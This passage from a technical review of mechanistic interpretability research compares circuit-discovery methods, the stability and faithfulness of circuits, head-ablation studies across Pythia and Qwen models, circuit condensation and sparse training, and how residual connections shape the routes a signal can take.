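Each difference in the first three rows should make the circuits of Chen and colleagues less alike, and their own checks with ACDC and Edge Pruning confirm this for the ablation rule and the objective. The two papers' results therefore don't contradict each other. Edge overlap can't show that two circuits compute the answer differently, so the evidence for "competing mechanisms" is incomplete. But Bayat Makou and colleagues never steered their search away from circuits it had already found, so they can't exclude a second mechanism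 that ACDC rarely finds. A penalised search that uses interchange ablation and targets the whole distribution would be a better test than either paper's.

Both studies support the defenders' other reply, that the circuits are causally relevant even if they aren't unique. Removing each copying circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits they found as meaningful, and object only to treating one of them as the mechanism.

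### How much of the variation is noise

Circuits can also differ because the edge scores are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added considerable noise to the variation between prompts.

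They then found circuits with EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same data. Averaged over three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges. With newly generated datasets, the overlap was 0.79. The difference is surprising because a resample and a new sample of the same size should vary about equally, and it may mean that the two tests are not directly comparable.

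Changing the settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the method gave IOI circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.07. But these circuits barely worked. They had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence of whether several good circuits exist.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

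Better scoring does remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG combines its slopes. Instead of using the average slope and the total change in the sender's output, their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \left(y_j^{(k+1)} - y_j^{(k)}\right)^\top \nabla_{h_i} m \Big|_{k/n},$$

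where $y_j^{(k)}$ is the sender's output at step $k$ between the corrupted and clean prompts. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

Some variation remains because different prompts use different circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts.

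These results fit with the copying study if sentence structure affects the circuit more than word frequency does. Chen and colleagues describe two circuits for the same prompts, which suggests that the model has redundant routes or that the test is too loose. Here the circuits differ between templates, which may mean that researchers have given one name to two tasks.

Faithfulness also varies between prompts, sometimes only because the denominator in its formula is close to zero. This happens when the full model barely distinguishes the clean and corrupted prompts, and it can make faithfulness extreme. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. The actual gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on prompts like this.

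### When the better circuit gets the lower score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether faithfulness can be used to pick the right circuit when a task has many candidates. The paper compares pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. It measures each circuit's faithfulness as how close its output distribution is to the full model's. It also measures, on separate prompts, how often the circuit gives the right kind of answer, which for most tasks means the same answer as the full model. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the second measure.

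The table covers circuits that four search methods found for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms in pretrained models. Edge-SP learns a gate for each edge. The numbers in brackets are the average percentage points lost by choosing the more faithful circuit in a misranked pair.

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
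| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The second measure always replaces the missing edges' values with values from other prompts, so the last two columns partly reflect the change in ablation rule. The first column is a fairer test of the score itself, and the losses there are small. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals could be chance, and others may occur because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely while getting slightly fewer answers right.

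The researchers attribute the errors to "context distortion", meaning that ablating the other edges changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal values of some ablated edges, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the original and new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 random restorations per pair. If the same procedure also reversed many correctly ranked pairs, it would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse.

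Faithfulness can still distinguish a circuit that works from one that doesn't. It is much less useful for choosing between circuits of equal size that have nearly the same faithfulness, which is the choice researchers face when a search returns many good candidates.

### Concentration without a single location

When a task has many small circuits, the size of the smallest one doesn't show how many edges take part in total. Suppose a task has 20 circuits of 50 edges each, no two circuits share an edge, and adding edges never makes a circuit worse. Then 50 edges are enough to perform the task, 1,000 take part, and breaking the task requires removing at least 20, one from each circuit.

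Reporting the share of repeated searches that select each edge is more informative, because it separates edges that nearly every circuit needs from edges that can replace one another. For example, a typical circuit for copying in Pythia-1.4b has 2.8% of the edges. The few edges that ACDC selects for every word set do little of the task by themselves, but the edges it selects for most word sets are together almost as accurate as a full circuit. Copying is therefore concentrated in edges that most searches select, although no single search identifies them.

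## How architecture, scale and training change concentration

The number of edges a task needs may depend on the model's design, size and training. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than the model's size. The paper compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by counting how many attention heads one must remove to destroy 80% of performance, starting with the heads whose removal does the most damage.

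| Model | IOI | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts the model knows | Recalling facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | can't do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models need 1 to 6 removals, and the Pythia models need 2 to 135. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, which the Qwen models use and the Pythia models don't.

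### Grouped query attention

In grouped query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, instead of each having its own. This saves memory, because a model that is writing text has to store the keys and values of every earlier token. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

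$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor,$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer. Venkatesh removes a head by zeroing its values, so each removal disables six of the 12 query heads. In the other two Qwen models, it disables seven. The top five heads in the paper's list of the most important IOI heads for Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. These all share one key-value head, so the list contains the same removal five times.

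A removal in Pythia disables only one head, so the two columns of counts use different units. The counts are easier to compare as shares of all the heads in a model.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B (384 heads) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (56 key-value heads, 336 query heads) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 5.7% | up to 10.7% |
| Facts the whole family knows | 13.0% | 1.8% |

The Qwen figures are the same for key-value heads and query heads, since each removal takes out a whole group. The 10.7% assumes that the six removals are in six different groups. By this measure, Qwen is still more concentrated on factual recall, but not on IOI and probably not on repeated sequences. The original count is still useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour with as few interventions as possible, but it doesn't show that fewer heads take part.

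Senthil Kumar's measurements also help test whether grouped query attention concentrates importance, because his graphs count query heads separately even in models that use it. The participation ratio of the EAP-IG scores estimates the effective number of edges. On IOI, it was 51 (2.5% of the graph's edges) for GPT-2 small, which uses ordinary attention. It was 331 (3.7%) for Llama-3.2-1B and 1,018 (2.3%) for Qwen3-4B, which both use grouped query attention. The models also differ in size and training, but there is no sign that grouping concentrates the scores.

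Importance scores also depend on where a head is zeroed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head before and after the layer's output matrix. After that matrix, each number in the output mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a slice of it doesn't isolate one head. On a copying task, the two methods' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. Zeroing the values, as Venkatesh does, avoids this mistake.

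Other differences between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families could explain the factual recall result. They had different training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh also gave the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen models questions to answer. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

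The choice of facts also has a large effect. Pythia-6.9B requires only four removals when tested on all the facts it recalls correctly, but 93 on the easier facts that every Pythia model recalls correctly. On IOI, the models' preference for the right name was weak before any removals. Their mean logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 3.56 in GPT-2 small, so a fairly small change could eliminate 80% of the preference.

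Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in Qwen2.5, in which factual recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. According to the paper's text, breaking factual recall in the 0.5B model takes eight removals, but the results table lists one, the same as for the larger models. The models did differ in a separate test, where ablating every head in layer 0 lowered factual accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B. Three sizes are too few to show whether the change is abrupt, and heads in layer 0 may matter for reasons unrelated to factual recall.

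### Retraining a model around a smaller circuit

Researchers can test what controls concentration more directly by measuring the same model before and after training. Senthil Kumar developed circuit condensation, which retrains a model so that it can perform a chosen task with fewer edges. The method starts with every edge open and repeats four steps.

1. **Rank.** Score the open edges with a version of EAP-IG.
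2. **Cut.** Close the lowest-scoring 30%, so that they carry values from the corrupted prompt.
3. **Retrain.** Keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for up to 500 steps. The aim is for the cut model to give the same probabilities as the original.
4. **Accept or restore.** Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of the starting level, both through the circuit and with every edge open. Perplexity on a mixed set of other texts, which measures how badly the model predicts them, may rise by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo the round and try a cut half as large, down to 5% of the open edges.

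The adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities because training it on the right answers could teach it a new way to solve the task through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar ran the method on four tasks in eight models, with three random seeds for each of the 32 combinations. The table gives the median size of the final circuits.

| Model | Edges in graph | IOI | Agreement | Repeated sequences | Docstring |
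|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,993 | 18 | 263 | 104 | 519 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,329 | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10,745 | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13,833 | 94 | 205 | 228 | 475 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

On average, the circuits were 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy. They were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations. The exceptions were agreement in GPT-2 small, with 453 edges instead of 240, and docstrings in Qwen3-0.6B, with 1,877 instead of 798. The reduction was about 18-fold on IOI and repeated sequences but only 5.1-fold on agreement and 2.7-fold on docstrings. In many docstring runs, accuracy was still perfect when the perplexity limit stopped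 further cuts, so smaller circuits may exist.

A control with frozen weights separates the effect of retraining from that of the search. It used the same ranking, schedule and stopping rule but never trained the adapter. Its circuits were larger in 29 of 32 combinations, by 7.4 times on average. Retraining without cutting edges barely changed the participation ratio, which ended at a median of 0.99 times its starting value. With retraining, cutting edges in random order gave circuits about 50 times larger than cutting them in ranked order. The small circuits therefore depend on both retraining and a good ranking.

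The effect was also mostly specific to the chosen task. After condensing IOI, Senthil Kumar ran an ordinary search on the retrained model and found that it needed a median of 16 times fewer edges for IOI than the original model did. The median for the other tasks did not change.

The loop does not always find the smallest circuit that retraining can produce. Senthil Kumar also trained the gates and the adapter together, without the loop. In 20 of 32 combinations, none of the settings he tried gave a circuit that met the accuracy and perplexity limits. But in five combinations the circuit was smaller than the loop's, including IOI in GPT-2 small, where it had five edges instead of 58.

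### Which edges the condensed circuits need

Small circuits make it practical to test necessity thoroughly. Senthil Kumar first removed each whole circuit, leaving all other edges intact, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random edges. The table shows median accuracies.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99% | 52% | 98% |
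| Agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Repeated sequences | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Docstring | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Each circuit's edges are therefore necessary as a set, at least in the retrained models. The removed edges carried values from a prompt with a different answer, which can explain why accuracy on agreement fell well below the 50% expected from guessing.

He then removed the edges of each circuit one at a time and called an edge individually necessary if accuracy fell by at least five percentage points, or about five more wrong answers on the 96 test prompts. The median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task. In circuits with eight edges or fewer, it was 100%.

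Circuits of matching accuracy from the original models usually had hundreds of edges, and the median share of edges whose removal alone noticeably lowered accuracy was 0%. Finding that a circuit is sufficient therefore gives almost no information about whether a particular edge in it is necessary.

Testing edges one at a time can't rule out a smaller circuit that also works, so Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits that had at most 13 edges (8,192 subsets for a 13-edge circuit). For 11 of the 19, no smaller subset kept accuracy within the limit, so they are exactly minimal under interchange ablation. Seven others could lose one to three edges and stay within the limit. The remaining circuit had 12 edges when three would have been enough.

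Judging by the reported sizes, 17 of these 19 circuits came from the two Gemma models and the other two from Llama-3.2-3B. The perplexity limit rarely stopped the method in Gemma, because retraining improved Gemma's predictions on the test texts. Exact minimality is therefore mainly a Gemma result, and nobody has shown it for the larger circuits in the other models.

Senthil Kumar also removed edges in pairs, with 169,476 ablations over 48 runs. Every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. Edges on the same route produce this pattern, while redundant edges produce a joint effect larger than the sum. The joint effect can also be smaller when one cut removes most of the model's lead for the right answer, leaving little for the other to remove.

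### The original model or the retrained one

A condensed circuit describes a model whose weights have changed. Showing that it also describes the original model is harder, and Senthil Kumar's own tests give mixed evidence.

The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit's divergence from the original model was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit found in the original model. But the adapter was trained to match the original model's outputs, so this close agreement is expected and doesn't show that the condensed circuits compute their answers in the same way as the original model.

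The condensed circuits also use edges that were already important. A median of 100% of their edges appeared in the EAP-IG circuit for the original model, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size. Some of this overlap is due to the method, which starts by removing the lowest-ranked edges while the model is still almost unchanged. The edges that remain at the end must therefore have ranked fairly high at the start.

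In a more independent test, Senthil Kumar checked whether the circuits could predict the original model's mistakes, using how strongly a circuit preferred the right answer to separate prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for equally small circuits from the original model. The larger, fully working circuits from the original model scored 0.981. Condensation therefore gives a better description of the original model at a given size, but a large circuit is still the most accurate.

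The clearest evidence of a changed mechanism comes from IOI. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with the signal from another prompt, then checked whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts. It did in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the matching circuit from the original model and 64.5% for the full original model, GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit therefore follows the algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does. Presumably, other routes in the original model can override the altered signal, and condensation removed some of them or made them less important.

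The list of heads fits this interpretation. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in the published circuit. It includes all three name movers but omits the previous-token heads and three of the eight backup name movers. The circuit from the original model has 61 heads, including 25 of the published 26.

Retraining also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the method never checks, by a median of 9% and a maximum of 74%. The circuits can also fail under other ablation rules. When averages replaced the missing edges, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B both scored zero. So condensation shows that a task can run on very few of a model's important edges after some retraining, but not that so few were enough before.

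### Training for sparsity in general

Condensation concentrates the circuit for one task at a time. Other researchers have trained models to be sparse before choosing any task, which removes the risk of fitting the model to a particular test.

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's dimensions.

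On 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, the circuits found in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as one of sufficiency.

An edge here is a single nonzero weight, for example between a neuron and one dimension of the residual stream, so these sizes aren't comparable with counts of edges between heads. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. An MLP block near the input produces one signal that marks a token as an opening quote and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 then uses the first signal to find the token and copies the second to the output.

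The researchers could predict mistakes from such circuits. In one task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole prompt, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model solve the task in similar ways.

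The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider improves this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, so that changing one unit in the sparse model could alter the dense model's behaviour as intended. They describe these results as preliminary.

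Later studies reach different conclusions about how much the circuits explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role on their own, far more than in dense models. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the model computes. Short, readable circuits may be easier to find in sparse models but not be the ones the models rely on.

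A less expensive approach leaves the weights dense and makes attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention edge between two token positions a gate that opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key at the two positions. They then continued training existing models to solve

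$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,[\text{open attention edges in layer } l] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \leq \tau.$$

The loss limit $\tau$ was slightly above the original model's loss. GPT-2 small's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 and OLMo-7B's from 2.25 to about 2.29, which raised their perplexities by about 2% and 4%. At these losses, GPT-2 small kept only 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. An average head in GPT-2 small therefore uses at most about nine pairs of positions in a text of 64 tokens.

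Draye and colleagues then counted the attention heads and edges needed to recover 90% of the logit difference on IOI and similar tasks. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, depending on the task and model. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, sparse GPT-2 small needed nine heads instead of 61.

Much of the reduction in attention edges is automatic, since a closed edge can't contribute to any circuit. The reduction in heads is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the computation itself became more concentrated. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model, so the counts don't all use the same ablation method.

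| Method | What training restricts | Reduction in circuit size | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit condensation | Edges between components, for one task | 8.1 times fewer edges on average | Qwen3-4B | About 3 GPU hours per run; perplexity up 9% |
| Weight-sparse training | Single weights | About 16 times fewer weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
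| Sparse attention | Attention edges between positions | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges | OLMo-7B | Perplexity up 2% to 4% |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. On a narrow task, it seems to concentrate the task's circuit even with no penalty on the number of edges. When Senthil Kumar fine-tuned his models on the four tasks, the participation ratio of their edge scores fell to 0.76 of its starting value, with a decrease in 23 of 32 combinations. EAP-IG then found circuits about half as large as in the original models, but still 4.7 times larger on average than the condensed ones.

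Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from rewards, may have the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. One model in each pair had supervised fine-tuning, and the other had further training on top of it. The study used EAP to score edges on maths problems that both models in a pair solved, and treated all the heads in a layer as one component.

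The study measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are far larger than the rest, and by entropy, which is high when scores are more varied. In a DeepSeek model trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, kurtosis on one set of problems fell from 303 to 189 for the longest excerpts of the model's answers. In a Mistral model trained with a related algorithm, PPO, it fell from 285 to 220. But for the shortest excerpts, the Mistral model's kurtosis rose from 422 to 528 and its entropy fell by half. The fourth pair used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of rewards. Kurtosis fell there too, but entropy rose for some excerpt lengths and fell for others.

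These results describe how estimated importance is distributed when every edge is open. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how many edges are sufficient or necessary, and EAP estimates effect sizes poorly. A model with more evenly spread scores could still have a small circuit.

Senthil Kumar's results don't confirm the pattern. In his models, GRPO lowered the participation ratio to 0.72 of its starting value, and the ratio fell in all ten combinations he tried. GRPO therefore increased concentration at least as much as supervised fine-tuning did. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the ratio to 1.88, but it also ruined the models, increasing perplexity more than 6,000-fold.

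He considers these runs inconclusive. In most of them the models almost never earned a reward, and in the rest they almost always did, so they had little to learn from. The two studies' tasks also differed, as maths problems take many steps to solve while Senthil Kumar's tasks need only one token. The evidence that fine-tuning concentrates a narrow task is fairly direct, but the claim that reinforcement learning spreads importance rests on edge scores from three pairs of models solving maths problems.

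### Larger models

Qwen3-4B's graph is about 22 times the size of GPT-2 small's, but its condensed circuits are not proportionally larger. The model needs more edges for IOI (135 compared with 58) but fewer for agreement (190 compared with 453) and repeated sequences (88 compared with 160). Senthil Kumar fitted a line to circuit size against graph size on logarithmic axes, leaving out the very small Gemma circuits. The slope was 0.10 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.41), whereas proportional growth would give a slope of 1.

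The share of edges in the circuit tends to fall as models grow, from a median of 7.5% in GPT-2 small to 0.37% in Qwen3-4B. This is mostly because larger models have more edges in total, so it is weak evidence that tasks are more concentrated in larger models. The trend also varies between model families. On the agreement task, circuits shrink with model size in Qwen3 but grow slightly in Llama. Senthil Kumar doesn't infer a scaling law from the eight models.

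Retraining may also hide an effect of model size. Before retraining, the participation ratio on IOI was about 20 times higher in Qwen3-4B than in GPT-2 small, roughly in proportion to their number of edges. Larger models may spread a task over more edges but still be able to perform it with a few after retraining. However, the ratio depends on thousands of small, uncertain scores, so it isn't enough to establish this.

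Venkatesh's removal counts show no consistent trend with model size either. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads that had to be removed to destroy 80% of performance rose from 22 to 28 on repeated sequences and from two to three on IOI, but fell from 36 to four on the facts each model knew.

The largest model with published edge-level measurements appears to be CodeLlama-13B. Its circuits have about as many edges as the IOI circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but the tasks differ, so the comparison can't show the effect of size alone. Researchers have studied larger models in other ways. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which found that the standard methods still worked, although the researchers only partly understood the components they located. Other teams have drawn attribution graphs for commercial models, but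 the edges in those graphs connect features learned by a separate network, not the model's own heads and MLP blocks.

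## What the residual pathway carries

An edge between distant layers relies on the residual stream to carry one component's output past the sublayers in between. A sublayer is one layer's attention heads taken together or one MLP block, and a skip connection carries the stream around it. "Removing a residual connection" can mean any of three experiments, including edge ablation.

### Bypassing, cutting and removing

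Let $x_k$ be the stream before sublayer $k$, and $F_k$ the sublayer's computation, including normalisation. *Hopscotch* (2025), which presents a method for skipping attention layers, puts a separate factor on each term of the sum:

$$x_{k+1} = s\,x_k + b\,F_k(x_k).$$

An ordinary transformer has $s = b = 1$. Setting $b = 0$ bypasses the sublayer, and setting $s = 0$ removes its skip connection. Cutting a single edge changes neither factor.

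The three interventions differ greatly in scale. GPT-2 small has 325 edges when drawn as a graph of 24 sublayers plus the embedding and the output. The table shows what each intervention removes at the 12th sublayer, the MLP block of layer 5.

| Intervention | Edges removed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass the sublayer | 13, to every later receiver | Whether anything later needs what this sublayer adds |
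| Cut one edge | 1 | Whether one receiver uses what one sender wrote |
| Remove the skip connection | 156, from every earlier sender to every later receiver | Whether the model can work when earlier outputs reach later components only through this sublayer |

Edge ablation normally subtracts only one sender's output from one receiver's input. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used this method on Mamba, a recurrent model whose 48 layers also add to a residual stream. In a separate experiment, they bypassed whole layers by setting the layers' outputs to zero.

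A skip connection is not a component in these graphs, so an edge search never tests what happens without it. A long edge passes along many skip connections, and cutting the edge leaves all of them working.

### Counting routes

A signal can enter each sublayer or skip it, so a network with $n$ sublayers has $2^n$ routes from input to output. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers and therefore $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, routes. A signal can reach sublayer $i$ in $2^{i-1}$ ways and get from there to the output in $2^{24-i}$ ways.

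| Sublayer | Routes from the input | Routes to the output | Routes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention, layer 0) | 1 | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 |
| 2 (MLP, layer 0) | 2 | 4,194,304 | 8,388,608 |
| 12 (MLP, layer 5) | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,388,608 |
| 24 (MLP, layer 11) | 8,388,608 | 1 | 8,388,608 |

Every sublayer lies on exactly half of the routes. With each step in depth, the number of routes into a sublayer doubles and the number onward from it halves, so their product stays the same. Early layers have more routes to the output but fewer routes into them, so route counts alone don't show that early layers matter more.

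Route counts are also a poor guide to importance. Half of the routes pass through the 12th sublayer and the other half through its skip connection, so bypassing the sublayer eliminates as many routes as removing the skip connection. Yet the first intervention removes 13 edges and the second removes 156.

Long edges lie on especially few routes. The edge from the MLP block of layer 0 to the attention heads of layer 10 is on only 16 of the 16.8 million. Yet the three-edge IOI circuit, a single route that includes this edge, usually chooses the right name.

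The total number of routes also depends on how finely one draws the graph. Treating the 12 heads of each layer as alternatives gives $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, routes through the same model.

### How much each route carries

Suppose each of the 24 sublayers multiplies its input by 0.1. A route through $k$ sublayers then carries $0.1^k$ of the original signal, and all the routes together carry $1.1^{24} \approx 9.85$ times the original signal. Routes through at most five sublayers make up 0.33% of all routes but carry 98% of that total. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.1, they would carry only 0.33% of the total.

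Real sublayers are nonlinear, so their routes don't separate this neatly. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive an expansion for a network that multiplies each block's output by $\lambda$:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The first sum contains what each block would output if it received only the original input $z$. The second describes how block $j$'s output changes because block $i$ adds to its input, where $F_j'$ is the derivative of $F_j$. The same block therefore appears in many terms, so one cannot switch off the terms separately.

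The number of terms grows as $2^n$ for any $\lambda$, but their sizes depend on $\lambda$. Dherin and Munn found that very deep networks without normalisation were hard to train at $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 1/n$ they could train networks with thousands of layers. Ordinary transformers have $\lambda = 1$ and rely on normalisation, so the first few terms may not describe them well.

The best-known measurements come from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, first described a residual network as a collection of routes. They trained a 54-block network to sort small images into ten classes, then deleted blocks while keeping the skip connections. Deleting a single block rarely affected performance noticeably, but deleting any layer from a network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to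 chance.

With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was about 20%, although only one route in 1,000 remained. Deletion removes a larger share of long routes than short ones. After ten deletions, 34% of the routes through five blocks survive, but only 1.5% of the routes through 17 blocks do.

Veit and colleagues also estimated how much routes of each length contribute to training. They sampled routes, measured the gradient that reached the input along each one, and multiplied the average by the number of routes of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, and these routes are 0.45% of all routes. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that training used mostly short routes, had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

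This is good evidence that long routes contribute little to training in such networks, but weaker evidence about concentration in language models. Adding up gradient sizes ignores that gradients from different routes can cancel, and 0.45% of $2^{54}$ routes is still about 80 trillion. Together, those routes can pass through every block in the network, so a small share of routes doesn't imply a small share of edges.

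### Gradient fan-in

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, use a much smaller count to explain why later layers often contribute less. The gradient at any point in the stream is a sum with one term for each later block, plus the part that comes straight back along the skip connections. Each block's term already combines everything behind it, so they don't count its routes separately. Including one for the output, their "gradient fan-in" for layer $l$ of $N$ is

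$$\phi_l = (N - l) + 2.$$

Across the 24 sublayers of GPT-2 small, fan-in falls from 25 at the first to 2 at the last, and the number of routes onward falls from 8,388,608 to 1. Fan-in is always one more than the sublayer's number of outgoing edges, so it reflects the same imbalance as the edge graph.

Ahmad and colleagues trained a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion parameters and recorded the size of each layer's gradients. The gradients shrank with depth roughly as the fan-in does, and their sizes had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the damage from bypassing each layer after training.

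Two further experiments tested whether gradient size was the cause. Rescaling all layers' gradients to the same size during training reduced the later layers' contribution and did not make them more important. However, this is a weak test, because the AdamW optimiser already compensates for much of the difference in gradient size.

In the other experiment, Ahmad and colleagues ran the last four layers of an eight-layer model two, three, three and five times, reusing the same weights. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and the layers became more important than the first four. But a layer that runs five times also does more of the computation. If bypassing it removes all five runs, the damage should increase even if gradients don't contribute.

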